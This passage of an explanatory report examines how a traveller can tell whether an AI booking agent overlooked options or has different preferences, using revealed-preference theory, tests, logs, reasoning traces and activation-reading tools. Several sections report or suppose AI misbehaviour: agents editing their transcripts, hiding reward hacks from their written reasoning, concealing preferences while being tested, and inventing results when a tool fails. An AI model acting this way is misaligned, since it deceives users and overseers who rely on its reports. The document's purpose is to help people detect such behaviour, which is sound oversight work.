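She can't tell from one booking whether the agent missed a room or had different preferences. There are 720 ways to rank six rooms and 63 sets of rooms that the agent might have considered, which makes 45,360 combinations. In 7,560 of them, the agent books room C. Those 7,560 include all 720 rankings, even the ones that put C last, because an agent that considered only C would have booked it anyway.

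### Inferring preferences from choices

Economists have inferred people's preferences from their choices since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed the revealed preference method. If someone picks the Grand when a guesthouse is also on offer, the choice reveals that they prefer the Grand. The main consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), requires that someone who picks *x* from a menu containing *y* never picks *y* from a menu containing *x*, where a menu is any set of options on offer. An agent that books the Grand over the guesthouse, but switches to the guesthouse when the site adds a hostel, breaks this rule.

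Language models can do very well on tests of whether choices are consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. Its average consistency score was above 0.997 out of 1, better than people's. But the question named both goods, so the model could hardly overlook one. An agent searching for a hotel has to find the options itself, and it can easily overlook a guesthouse.

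Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, asked what choices reveal about someone who picks the best of the options they notice. Without some assumption about what people notice, the answer is nothing, as the 7,560 combinations suggest. They therefore assumed that removing an option someone hasn't noticed doesn't change what else they notice. If Γ(*S*) is the set of options considered from menu *S*, then

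Γ(*S*) = Γ(*S* without *x*) whenever *x* is not in Γ(*S*).

A rule Γ for choosing which options to consider is an attention filter if deleting an option it leaves out doesn't change which options it keeps. An agent that reads only the first page of results has an attention filter, because deleting a hotel from page two leaves page one as it was. An agent that skips every hotel costing more than the average search result may not have one. Deleting an expensive hotel it had skipped lowers the average, so the agent may now skip hotels it considered before.

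The table adapts an example from the paper. The agent's choices form a cycle, and two quite different agents could have made them.

| On offer | The agent books | Considered, if it ranks hostel > Grand > guesthouse | Considered, if it ranks Grand > guesthouse > hostel |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Grand | Grand, guesthouse | All three |
| Grand, guesthouse | Grand | Both | Both |
| Guesthouse, hostel | Guesthouse | Guesthouse | Both |
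| Grand, hostel | Hostel | Both | Hostel |

The two explanations differ on the hostel, but under both the agent prefers the Grand to the guesthouse. Removing an option the agent hadn't noticed would not change its choice, yet when the guesthouse is removed from the full menu, the agent switches from the Grand to the hostel. So the agent had considered the guesthouse and preferred the Grand.

The rule can correct a false impression. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a shopper who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, and an agent may similarly read only the first page of a booking site. Suppose that page shows two places. The site always includes the Grand and the hostel if they're free, never shows the guesthouse with the hostel, and adds an apartment only if there's space. The agent never books the guesthouse when the hostel is free, so it seems to prefer the hostel to the guesthouse.

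When all four places are available, the agent books the Grand. When the hostel sells out, the guesthouse moves onto the first page and the agent books that instead. When the Grand sells out too, the apartment moves up and the agent books it. Each time, the agent changes its booking because a place it hadn't booked sold out. It therefore ranks the Grand above the hostel and the guesthouse above the Grand, so it prefers the guesthouse to the hostel.

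The method needs such reversals to work. If an agent's choices satisfy WARP, they reveal neither its preferences nor its attention, because it may have considered only the option it picked each time. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) describes this as a serious problem, since a sizable share of real choices are consistent. An agent could make the same booking the traveller would have made from every possible menu and still have completely different preferences.

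Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest that tracking what people look at can help, and an agent's record of opened pages shows roughly this. They also show that if someone always considers at least two options, their choices between pairs reveal their whole ranking. That assumption is reasonable for an agent with two full listings in front of it.

### An agent that misreads the menu

An AI agent can miss options, as the shopper in the supermarket can, but unlike the shopper it can also include options that are not in the set it was asked to choose from. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization and gets one from a political science journal.

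In their model, the agent turns the menu *S* into a set *I*(*S*), which may lack some of the options in *S* and include others that were never there. It then recommends its favourite from *I*(*S*). The user sees the menu and the recommendation, but not *I*(*S*). Kops and Tsakas make one assumption about the misreading, which they call monotonicity:

if *S* is part of *T*, then *I*(*S*) is part of *I*(*T*).

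For example, the agent may be wrong about what counts as economics and what counts as social science, but it knows that economics is part of social science.

Suppose the traveller asks for a quiet place in the old town and the agent recommends the guesthouse. She then asks for any place in the old town, and the agent recommends the Grand. The agent considered the guesthouse for the narrower request, so by monotonicity it also considered the guesthouse for the wider one. It must therefore rank the Grand above the guesthouse.

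Kops and Tsakas prove that an agent's recommendations fit their model if and only if the preferences inferred this way never form a cycle, a condition they call No Shifted Cycles. If we inferred from another pair of requests that the agent ranks the guesthouse above the Grand, no monotonic misreading could explain its recommendations.

They also prove that the user can infer nothing about the agent's ranking from its recommendations beyond these comparisons and what follows from chaining them together. Similarly, the user can be sure that the agent considered an option on a menu only if the agent recommended that option from the menu or from some part of it.

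Monotonicity is a stronger assumption than it looks. If an agent considers room A when A is the only room on offer, it must also consider A in every longer list that includes it. The model by Kops and Tsakas therefore can't describe an agent that would notice A by itself but misses it among 50 listings, although an attention filter can. Their model is better suited to misunderstood requests than to crowded search results.

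### Right recommendations from the wrong preferences

In the next table, the traveller ranks the Grand first, the guesthouse second and the hostel third. One agent ranks the hostel first but never considers it. The other shares her ranking but mistakes the Grand for the guesthouse, the guesthouse for the hostel and the hostel for the Grand. This could happen if a formatting error shifted the names in a table by one row.

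| On offer | She would choose | Agent that wants the hostel but never considers it | Agent that shares her ranking but mixes up the places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand | Grand | Grand | Guesthouse |
| Guesthouse | Guesthouse | Guesthouse | Hostel |
| Hostel | Hostel | Guesthouse | Grand |
| Grand, guesthouse | Grand | Grand | Guesthouse |
| Guesthouse, hostel | Guesthouse | Guesthouse | Grand |
| Grand, hostel | Grand | Grand | Grand |
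| All three | Grand | Grand | Grand |

The agent that wants the hostel recommends what the user would want from every menu with a real choice. Kops and Tsakas give an example with the same result. The recommendations in it show only that the agent ranks the Grand above the guesthouse, so the hostel could be anywhere in its ranking. Kops and Tsakas conclude that every recommendation can suit the user even though the agent's preferences differ from hers.

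That conclusion needs a qualification within their own model, which includes menus with only one option. If the agent had recommended the hostel when nothing else was on offer, monotonicity would mean that it also considers the hostel in every longer list. It would have to rank the hostel last, because it never picks the hostel over anything else. So agreement on every menu, including those with one option, would prove that the agent shares her ranking. In practice, few people ask an agent to choose from a list of one. And if the agent can overlook options in longer lists, even agreement on every menu would not prove this.

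The agent that mixes up the places comes from another of the paper's examples, with hotels in place of letters. It recommends the guesthouse over the Grand, which looks like a difference in taste. Its misreading satisfies a stricter condition called double monotonicity, under which *I*(*S*) is part of *I*(*T*) only when *S* is part of *T*. Kops and Tsakas show that the only misreadings that meet this condition are consistent mix-ups, where each option stands in for exactly one option, possibly itself. A user can then work out which place the agent mistakes for which from its recommendations on one-option menus, and its ranking from those on longer menus.

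Recovering the agent's preferences doesn't stop it from recommending the wrong hotel. To prevent that, Kops and Tsakas add a condition called idempotence, which requires the agent's interpretation of a menu to stay the same if the agent interprets it again. The mixed-up agent fails because it reads the Grand as the guesthouse and would then read the guesthouse as the hostel. An agent that meets both conditions reads every menu correctly.

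The paper matches this last kind of agent with WARP, but the match isn't quite right. An agent could recommend any place offered alone and otherwise always recommend the Grand, even when the Grand isn't on the list. It would satisfy the paper's definition of WARP and pass its test for double monotonicity, though it should fail both. So a tester should also check that every recommendation was on the list.

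Neither stricter condition lets the agent leave out an option, because a mix-up has as many options as the original menu. The conditions make the agent's preferences fully visible partly by ruling out missing options.

### Two tests for the traveller

The traveller can learn more by changing what the agent knows or what it can book. She could tell it about room A, as in the six-room example, or see what it does when C is no longer available. The table applies both tests to the two agents from that example and adds an agent with both faults. As before, the misaligned agents may book only rooms worth at least 70 to her, while the agent that shares her values has no minimum.

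| Agent | First booking | After she names A | If C is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares her values, has found only C, D and E | C | A | D |
| Misaligned, has found all six | C | C | B |
| Misaligned, has found only C, D and E | C | C | No acceptable room |

Naming A tests the agent's preferences, and removing C tests what else it had found. If the agent turns to B when C is gone, it probably had B in view all along and preferred C, which an agent with her values wouldn't have done. If it turns to D, she should suspect that it hadn't found A or B, though it might also rank D above them. (If the agent that shares her values had the same minimum of 70, it would report that it had found nothing acceptable, which would be just as informative.)

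Both tests can mislead her, because an agent may take the mention of A as a hint that she wants it and switch for that reason alone. She can check this by naming room F, which is worth nothing to her, in the same neutral words. If the agent books F, it is treating the mention of a room as a hint.

Removing C may prompt the agent to search again and find B for the first time. An attention filter allows this, because it requires the set of considered options to stay the same only when the removed option is one the agent hadn't considered. Giving the agent its earlier results with C deleted can prevent a new search.

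The tests also assume that the agent books the room it ranks highest among those it considers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't confirm this. The paper splits behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. For example, an agent that always books its favourite room behaves exactly like one with the opposite ranking that always books its least favourite.

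Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. More tests don't solve it either, because the proof holds even for an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation. The paper is about machines inferring human preferences, but the argument also applies to people inferring a machine's preferences. A traveller can reasonably assume that a booking agent isn't trying to book the room it ranks lowest, but the tests can't establish that.

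### Random variation and the effect of other options

Kops and Tsakas assume that the agent gives one fixed answer for each menu. Real agents' answers vary from run to run, and a single slip can create a circle where none exists. An agent that slips 2% of the time has a 72% chance of slipping at least once in a single pass through all 63 menus that can be made from six rooms.

Repeating each menu helps separate chance from a real effect. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) did this in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* with Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of answers. They measured the odds between the right answer and its strongest rival, then added another answer to the list. The odds shouldn't change if they depend only on the original two answers.

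The researchers ran every list twice. Let Δ be the change in the logarithm of the odds when they add an answer, and let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the differences between repeated runs of the shorter and longer lists. They averaged

Δ² − (*n*₁² + *n*₂²) / 2

over many questions, which removes the part of the change that chance would produce. For instance, if Δ is typically 0.25 and repeated runs typically differ by 0.15, the real change is about √(0.0625 − 0.0225) = 0.20.

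Every kind of added answer had an effect 1.2 to 3 times as large as the variation between runs. Even an answer from an unrelated subject, which Jev gave a probability of at most 0.1%, typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2. With 255 answers on the list, the typical factor was about 2.8. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models answering survey questions, where removing an answer with very little probability changed the relative probabilities of the others.

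Jev is a classifier that receives every answer in the request, so an incomplete search can't explain why its odds shifted. An agent may likewise change its booking after a room disappears because its scores depend on which other rooms are listed. To check for this, the traveller should also remove a room that she expects to make no difference, such as F, and see how often the booking changes.

Scoring each option in a separate yes-or-no question almost eliminated the effect in Jev, but Jev then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. An agent tested on one room at a time might likewise seem more consistent than it is when comparing a full list.

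According to *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018), the usual statistical methods fail to identify preferences when choices are random and the agent may also overlook options. The paper's remedy is to include a default option that takes no effort to consider. For example, the traveller could give the agent a refundable reservation that it may keep. If the agent prefers every other room on the list to the reservation, it will keep the reservation only when it has considered none of the others.

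### Wording, and agents that recognise a test

The way she describes room A can also decide the result. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had language models choose a hotel room for a user from each of 240 pairs. They used the choices to calculate how much extra per night each model would accept for a feature. For access to the hotel's club, the figure was HK$1,874 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with HK$437 for people in an earlier study. The prompt explained that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut that explanation, the model's figure fell to HK$864.

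If the traveller describes A in three enthusiastic sentences and the agent switches to it, her description may have caused the switch. She should give A's details in the same form and at the same length as the other listings. The order of the rooms also matters, since several smaller models in the study kept picking the first room regardless of its features.

What the agent knows about her has to stay the same too. When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the user was a student on a tight budget, it always chose the cheaper room. When they said that a company was paying and wanted the user to be comfortable, the price the model's choices implied for club access rose from HK$849 to more than HK$92,000. *Revealed Rationality* also cites a finding that giving models themselves personas such as "economist" made their choices substantially less consistent.

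An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. A request with six neatly formatted rooms and one deletion doesn't look much like an ordinary booking. The agent might compare the rooms more carefully than usual, and an agent trying to hide a preference for C could choose as the traveller would until the test was over. The traveller can make this less likely by testing during real bookings, for example by noting what the agent does when C sells out. That gives her fewer results, and prices and other vacancies may have changed at the same time.

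### How many menus she needs

Kops and Tsakas also assume that the user sees a recommendation from every possible menu. Six rooms make 63 menus, ten make 1,023, and twenty make more than a million. If the agent always considers both rooms when it sees only two, the user can find its ranking from pairs alone, which takes 15 menus for six rooms and 190 for twenty.

The traveller needs even fewer comparisons to explain a single booking. She can ask the agent to choose between C, the room it booked, and each room she would have preferred, here A and B, repeating each comparison a few times in both orders. If the agent picks A over C when shown both, it probably overlooked A in its own search. If it picks C over both A and B, a longer search wouldn't have got her either of them.

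## Inspecting the agent's information

The traveller can learn from a direct choice between rooms A and C that her agent probably overlooked A, but not why. The agent may have relied on an old note that she likes chain hotels, the booking site's instructions may have excluded guesthouses, or A's page may have failed to load. To find out, she has to look at the information the agent used, but she can see less of it than the companies involved can.

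### Where the information sits

The table assumes that a booking site deploys the agent and rents the model from the developer that trained it, which also runs it.

| Source of information | What the user can see | What the deployer can see | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's instructions | Usually nothing | Everything | What reaches the model |
| Conversation | Everything she and the agent wrote | Everything | What reaches the model |
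| Retrieved pages | Links or a log, if the product has them | Everything, if it keeps logs | What reaches the model |
| Stored memory | Saved notes, if the product has a memory page | Everything it stores | The notes that reach the model |
| Connected accounts, such as email | The account, but not always what the agent read in it | What the agent fetched | What reaches the model |
| What the model learned in training | Only its effects | Only its effects | The training data and the model's parameters |

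With Dots, OpenAI is both deployer and developer, so both columns apply to it. If the booking site runs a downloadable model on its own computers, the developer sees none of the traveller's data. Even when the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer's contract or privacy rules may stop its staff from reading the data.

Even the developer can't simply look up what a model learned, because the parameters are so hard to interpret.

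### Logs and memory pages

A log of searches and tool calls is the most direct evidence of what the agent looked at. A good log records every query, filter, result, opened page and error. It can show that an option appeared in the results and that the agent never opened its page, but not whether the model took in the contents of a page the agent did open.

The software that runs the tools should write the log, because an agent may alter a record it can edit. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites a finding by the AI evaluator METR that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

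Most logs record what an agent did, but a room is often missing from the options it presents because of something it didn't do. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) argues that an agent acting for someone should also record its decisions not to act. The paper is purely theoretical, but the idea would be easy to apply to a hotel search. The log could list each hotel listing the agent saw and skipped, and any guesthouse it decided not to phone.

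A memory page lists the notes an agent has saved about its user, so she can find any that are wrong or out of date. However, the page doesn't usually show which notes affected a particular booking. An accurate note can also mislead the agent, which may read "Stayed at the Grand four times" as a preference and search for similar places. And the page can't list conclusions the agent never saved, such as a guess about her income that it makes again each time it reads her email.

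### Explanations before the agent acts

The traveller can also ask the agent what it is assuming. Companies usually offer explanations after an agent has acted, but Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that an agent should also explain itself before it does anything irreversible.

In Desai and Riedl's example, a user tells an agent to get a document to an office by 9 a.m. tomorrow and adds that it's urgent. The agent pays $150 for a courier and reports that the document will arrive before 10 a.m. The agent could explain afterwards that it chose an expensive service because she stressed urgency and set no price limit. If it had explained this before paying, she could have set a limit. She could also have pointed out that delivery before 10 might be too late, a problem they don't mention.

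A *Washington Post* reporter's OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, including delivery, without asking first. The reporter found out from a credit card notification in time to cancel or dispute the charge, but some actions an agent takes can't be undone.

The legal argument for explanations is that they help users see whether an agent has acted within its authority. An agent that spends more than its budget has clearly exceeded its authority, and the user can see this for herself. But if it passes over a cheaper offer because its deployer prefers another seller, she may need an explanation even to suspect a problem. Explanations also help her give more precise instructions next time.

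Desai and Riedl accept that constant requests for confirmation would annoy people, and that a bad explanation can give users a false sense of security. They leave open whether an agent should explain itself while planning, after planning or after each action. The best time for an explanation that reveals missing options is before the search. If the agent explains itself just before payment, it can describe the room it chose, but it has already left out the guesthouses.

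An agent's stated plans are also easier to check than its stated motives. If it writes that it will search within two kilometres of the conference centre, but the log shows a one-kilometre filter, the traveller can see the mismatch without knowing how the model works. The traveller can check the agent's list of rejected options against the log too.

### Does written reasoning contain the real reasons?

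Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. An agent's assumptions may appear there without anyone asking for them, but the text can also leave out what determined the agent's choice.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models mention hints added to questions when they use those hints to reach their answers. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. An agent could likewise pick a hotel because of a line about sponsors and mention only its location.

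METR (2025) cites a Google DeepMind finding that a model's chain of thought is more faithful when the model can't complete the task without it. An agent may need to write out its reasoning to compare 40 rooms on price, distance and noise, but it can type "hotel" into a search box without doing so. The written reasoning may therefore contain the least information about the choice of search term, which is the decision that excludes the guesthouse.

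Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for "reward hacks" to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the accompanying report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

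Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. The model would then have mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was getting slightly better.

This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty was why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run. Dragan and Popa cite this case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. A booking site that trained its agent never to write about commissions might likewise get an agent that still favours options that pay them.

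Newer models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers who run the model can read these numbers regardless of what it writes. The simplest tool for this is a probe, a small program trained to recognise one thing in the activations.

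*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a dashboard that used probes to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them, including their age, gender and education. Each entry began as "unknown" and changed as they talked. The readings became steadily more accurate for men but improved little for women, so some users may have seen a misleading profile. The researchers were surprised by this and wanted to study it with a broader group.

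A probe finds only what someone trained it to find, and probably nobody has trained one to detect whether a model thinks a traveller dislikes guesthouses. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a more open-ended method that translates activations into ordinary text. One copy of the model receives an activation and writes a short description of it. Another copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction, training reduces the average of

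1 − cos(*h*, *ĥ*),

a form given in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so a perfect match in direction scores 0.

The resulting text can include traits such as the user's gender or occupation, if the model could have inferred them from the context. These inferences matter for bookings, because Reusens and colleagues found that Gemini accepted far higher prices when told that a company was paying. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a tool, "Latent Mirror", that would let people ask a system what patterns it has inferred from their behaviour and trace the answer to past conversations and internal activity.

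Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, during a check for destructive coding, translations of Claude's activations into text showed signs that Claude suspected a test in 16% of cases, although Claude never wrote this. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular coding benchmark and below 1% for real conversations. A traveller who tests her agent with artificial menus has reason to worry that it also suspects a test, but she can't read the activations of a model that runs on someone else's computers.

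Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They asked the model about a blog author's age, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from translations of a few of its own activations than from the text. The model evidently picked up more than it could report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a more capable model may have less of this unreported knowledge to uncover.

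The method was less helpful for finding out why a model gave a particular answer. Bazzani and Mossing marked the correct answers to 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square, then put the square beside a wrong answer to the 31st. If the model got that question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed, and asked a judge to determine from the translation whether the square had misled it. A better version of the method improved most results on other tasks, but not this one. Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. To learn whether an agent recommended a hotel because of a line about sponsors, someone should still remove the line and run the agent again.

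In another test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and the researchers kept the cases where the model invented a result without admitting it. The translations sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records", though the results varied greatly between training runs. A booking agent whose search fails might similarly report that no guesthouse is free. A log showing the failed tool call would be easier to obtain and more reliable than a translation.

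The translations can also be wrong. One translation from Anthropic's method described a text as containing the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it didn't. Researchers can catch that kind of mistake by checking the text, but they can't easily check claims about the model's thinking. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that the usual training makes translations more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. A different training signal kept the benefit and slowed the growth of these errors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a description can be good enough to identify an activation without explaining the model's behaviour.

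The method also requires a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation it reads. Probes require less. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can detect an internal signal of reward hacking in real time, though Goodfire sells tools of this kind.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that translation tools were forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but weren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A deployer could reasonably use such a tool to decide which bookings a person should examine, but shouldn't treat the absence of warning signs as proof that the agent isn't hiding anything.

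### When nobody can check the answer

Researchers could score these tools because they knew the author's age or could see that a tool was broken. But a principal most needs help when she can't check the answer herself. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives an example in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault while the diamond's owner watches through a camera. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI might have information showing that the diamond is gone, but the owner would see nothing wrong on the camera. She needs a way to get the AI to report that information.

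The natural proposal is to train a "reporter", a program that reads the AI's internal activity and answers questions about the vault. People would train it on cases where they are sure of the answer and hope that its answers stay truthful in cases where they can't tell.

The counterexample is a reporter that learns to predict what a person would believe. Suppose the traveller asks the reporter whether rooms are quiet at night. The agent has read local noise records, but the people who trained the reporter judged rooms from photographs and reviews.

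| Room | Truth | What the trainers would believe | Truthful reporter | Reporter that predicts the trainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above a nightclub, with many complaints | Noisy | Noisy | Noisy | Noisy |
| On a courtyard, with praise from light sleepers | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
| Pretty photographs, but night trains behind the building | Noisy | Quiet | Noisy | Quiet |

The trainers can use only cases where they know the answer, like the nightclub and the courtyard, and both reporters get those right. The reporters differ on the room by the railway, where the traveller needs the truth. Better-informed trainers would notice the trains, but the same problem would arise with something else they couldn't detect.

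Christiano and colleagues considered ways to favour the truthful reporter, such as preferring simpler programs or ones that need less computation, but found possible counterexamples to these too. If the AI's concepts are very different from people's, translating them could be harder than predicting what a person would say, and a preference for simplicity would then select the wrong reporter. These counterexamples are hypothetical and don't show that an ordinary booking agent's reporter would fail this way.

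Translating activations avoids part of the problem, because the main training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than answers people agree with. But accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee truthful or useful text. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a translator could score well by repeating the text that produced the activation. On two of their tests, including the one on books, results got worse with longer training even as reconstruction improved.

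Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a simpler case of a model failing to give an answer it could produce. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, it got only 48.1% right, about the same as guessing. Weakening one internal feature linked to refusal raised its accuracy to 93%. The researchers could measure this recovery because they already knew the correct answers.

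Even a perfect reporter could describe only what the agent has some information about. If the agent has never come across a particular guesthouse, in training or in its search, reading its activations will not reveal the guesthouse's name.

### One booking from request to log

Suppose the traveller asks for a quiet room near the conference centre for two nights, at no more than €150 a night. Room A is in a guesthouse 1.4 kilometres away and costs €140. The table shows the steps the agent takes and where it could miss or discard Room A.

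| Step | What the record contains | How room A could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| State the plan | "Hotels within 1 km, up to €150" | The plan excludes guesthouses and anything beyond 1 km |
| Search | "Quiet hotel near conference centre", 60 results | A isn't among the 60 |
| Filter by distance | 25 removed, 35 left | A is among the 25 |
| Open listings | 8 opened, 27 skipped | A is among the 27 |
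| Read listings | 8 pages, one cut short | A's page ends before its courtyard rooms |
| Compare rooms | 3 shortlisted, 5 rejected with reasons | A is among the 5 |

The plan is the easiest place for the traveller to catch the mistake. Before the agent has searched for anything, she can read "hotels within 1 km" and reply that she'd also take a guesthouse and would be happy to walk two kilometres.

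If she looks only afterwards, how hard it is to find out what happened to A depends on where it dropped out. If the agent filtered it out, skipped it or rejected it, A's name is in the log. If its page was cut short, A appears among the rooms the agent read, so she might conclude that the agent had considered it fully and judged it unsuitable, unless she noticed that the text was incomplete. If the search never returned A, its name isn't in the log. She could still notice that the query contains the word "hotel", or find A through a map or a friend and see that it isn't among the 60 results.

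She may then want to know where "hotel" came from, since she asked for a room. If her memory page contains "usually stays in hotels", that note is the likely source. Otherwise, the booking site can check whether its own instructions mention hotels. If nothing in those instructions, the conversation or her email suggests hotels, the model probably supplied the word from its training, and neither the log nor the memory page will show why.

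## Correcting the agent's information

Suppose the traveller finds the note "usually stays in hotels" on her agent's memory page and suspects that it kept the agent from looking at guesthouses. She could delete the note, give the agent a better source of information, or tell it about room A. The right remedy depends on what is wrong with the agent's information.

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
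| The agent believes something false | It thinks she stays only in hotels | Change the belief |
| It lacks a fact | It doesn't know that night trains pass behind a hotel | Add a source, such as a noise map |
| It doesn't know about an option | It has never come across the guesthouse | Name the option, or that kind of option |
| It uses a true fact that shouldn't matter | It knows she is well paid, so it favours expensive rooms | Hide the fact or limit its effect |

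None of these remedies works on a misaligned agent, which can know about room A and still book C.

### Editing stored memory

A false belief is easiest to correct when the agent has stored it as a note, because the traveller can read the note and change it. But if she only mentions that things have changed, the agent may keep acting on the old note. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 400 scenarios in which a user's remark makes an earlier fact out of date without contradicting it. For example, someone who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The best existing model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 55.2% of the tests.

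Its results depended heavily on the question. When both remarks were about the same thing, such as where the user lives, and the researchers asked directly whether the old fact still held, it gave the right answer 92% of the time. When it had to make a plan that depended on the new fact, it succeeded 71% of the time. When the question assumed the old fact, it objected only 30% of the time. So if a traveller corrects the note and then asks for "my usual kind of hotel", the agent may go back to using the old information.

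Separate memory software didn't reliably help. When one such system, LightMem, stored a new fact, the old one was among the top three memories it recalled in about 60% of cases, but it marked only 3% of those old facts for updating. Chao and colleagues tested only implied changes, and an explicit correction should be easier to follow. The traveller should therefore write "I'm happy to stay in guesthouses, so ignore earlier notes about hotels" instead of just mentioning a guesthouse she enjoyed.

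She should also be careful about letting a model edit the notes for her, because changing one note by hand is safer than asking the agent to tidy its memory. *PACMI* (2026) found that when a model rewrote old memories in place, it answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, mainly because the earlier values were gone. Keeping the old note and marking it as out of date avoids this. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete the five stored facts closest to each new statement. The model also deleted unrelated facts, and the search found neither the old nor the new version of 13% of the facts. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that, in its clearest case, repeated rewriting made an agent worse at the problems its memories came from.

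Even when its note is correct, an agent can write an answer that depends on the old fact without mentioning it. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, give the example of weekend suggestions that still suit Seattle after the user has moved to Austin. When they checked only what such open-ended answers stated, they caught between 6% and 38% of the outdated assumptions. They then checked whether the answer fitted the new value of each changed fact. This raised the score on the tests by Chao and colleagues from 68.6% to 73.6%, though it didn't help on a harder set of cases. The traveller can check a shortlist the same way. If all three rooms are still in hotels, she has reason to check the search queries, even if the agent doesn't mention her supposed preference.

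### Adding a source

If the agent lacks a fact, the traveller can give it a document, or a booking site can connect it to a database. Neither has to retrain the model. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) changed facts in an external database and found that models could use the changed facts to answer questions that took several steps.

Supplying a fact doesn't guarantee that the agent will rely on it. *CRANE* (2026) gave models that process images a fact that conflicted with a picture. In their written reasoning, the models typically described the picture, acknowledged the conflict and then rejected the supplied fact. One model used supplied facts correctly 23.7% of the time in ordinary cases and 6.1% of the time when the picture disagreed. An agent might likewise read that night trains pass behind a hotel but still recommend it because its photographs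 look peaceful.

A model can also abandon facts in its prompt when they are challenged. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used prompts to convince a model of false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. The model applied these facts in related tasks but often abandoned them when another model argued against them. It may have had less reason to abandon a true fact, but a hotel's own page could still contain a persuasive case that its rooms are quiet. The traveller could tell the agent which source to trust when sources conflict.

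### Telling the agent about an option

An agent may need to learn about new actions as well as new facts. In *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning*, Innes, Lascarides and colleagues (2018) studied an agent that starts out unaware of some of the actions it could take. In their example, a farming agent knows about seeds and fertiliser, but its barley comes out deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus is responsible and recommends fungicide. The agent had no concept of fungus or fungicide, and probably wouldn't have discovered them by planting more barley.

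When an expert mentions a new action, the agent adds it to its model of the problem. It then has to learn what the action does and how it affects the reward, by trying it and asking questions. Each message from the expert contains at most one unfamiliar term, because the number of possible connections between causes and effects grows extremely fast with each new term.

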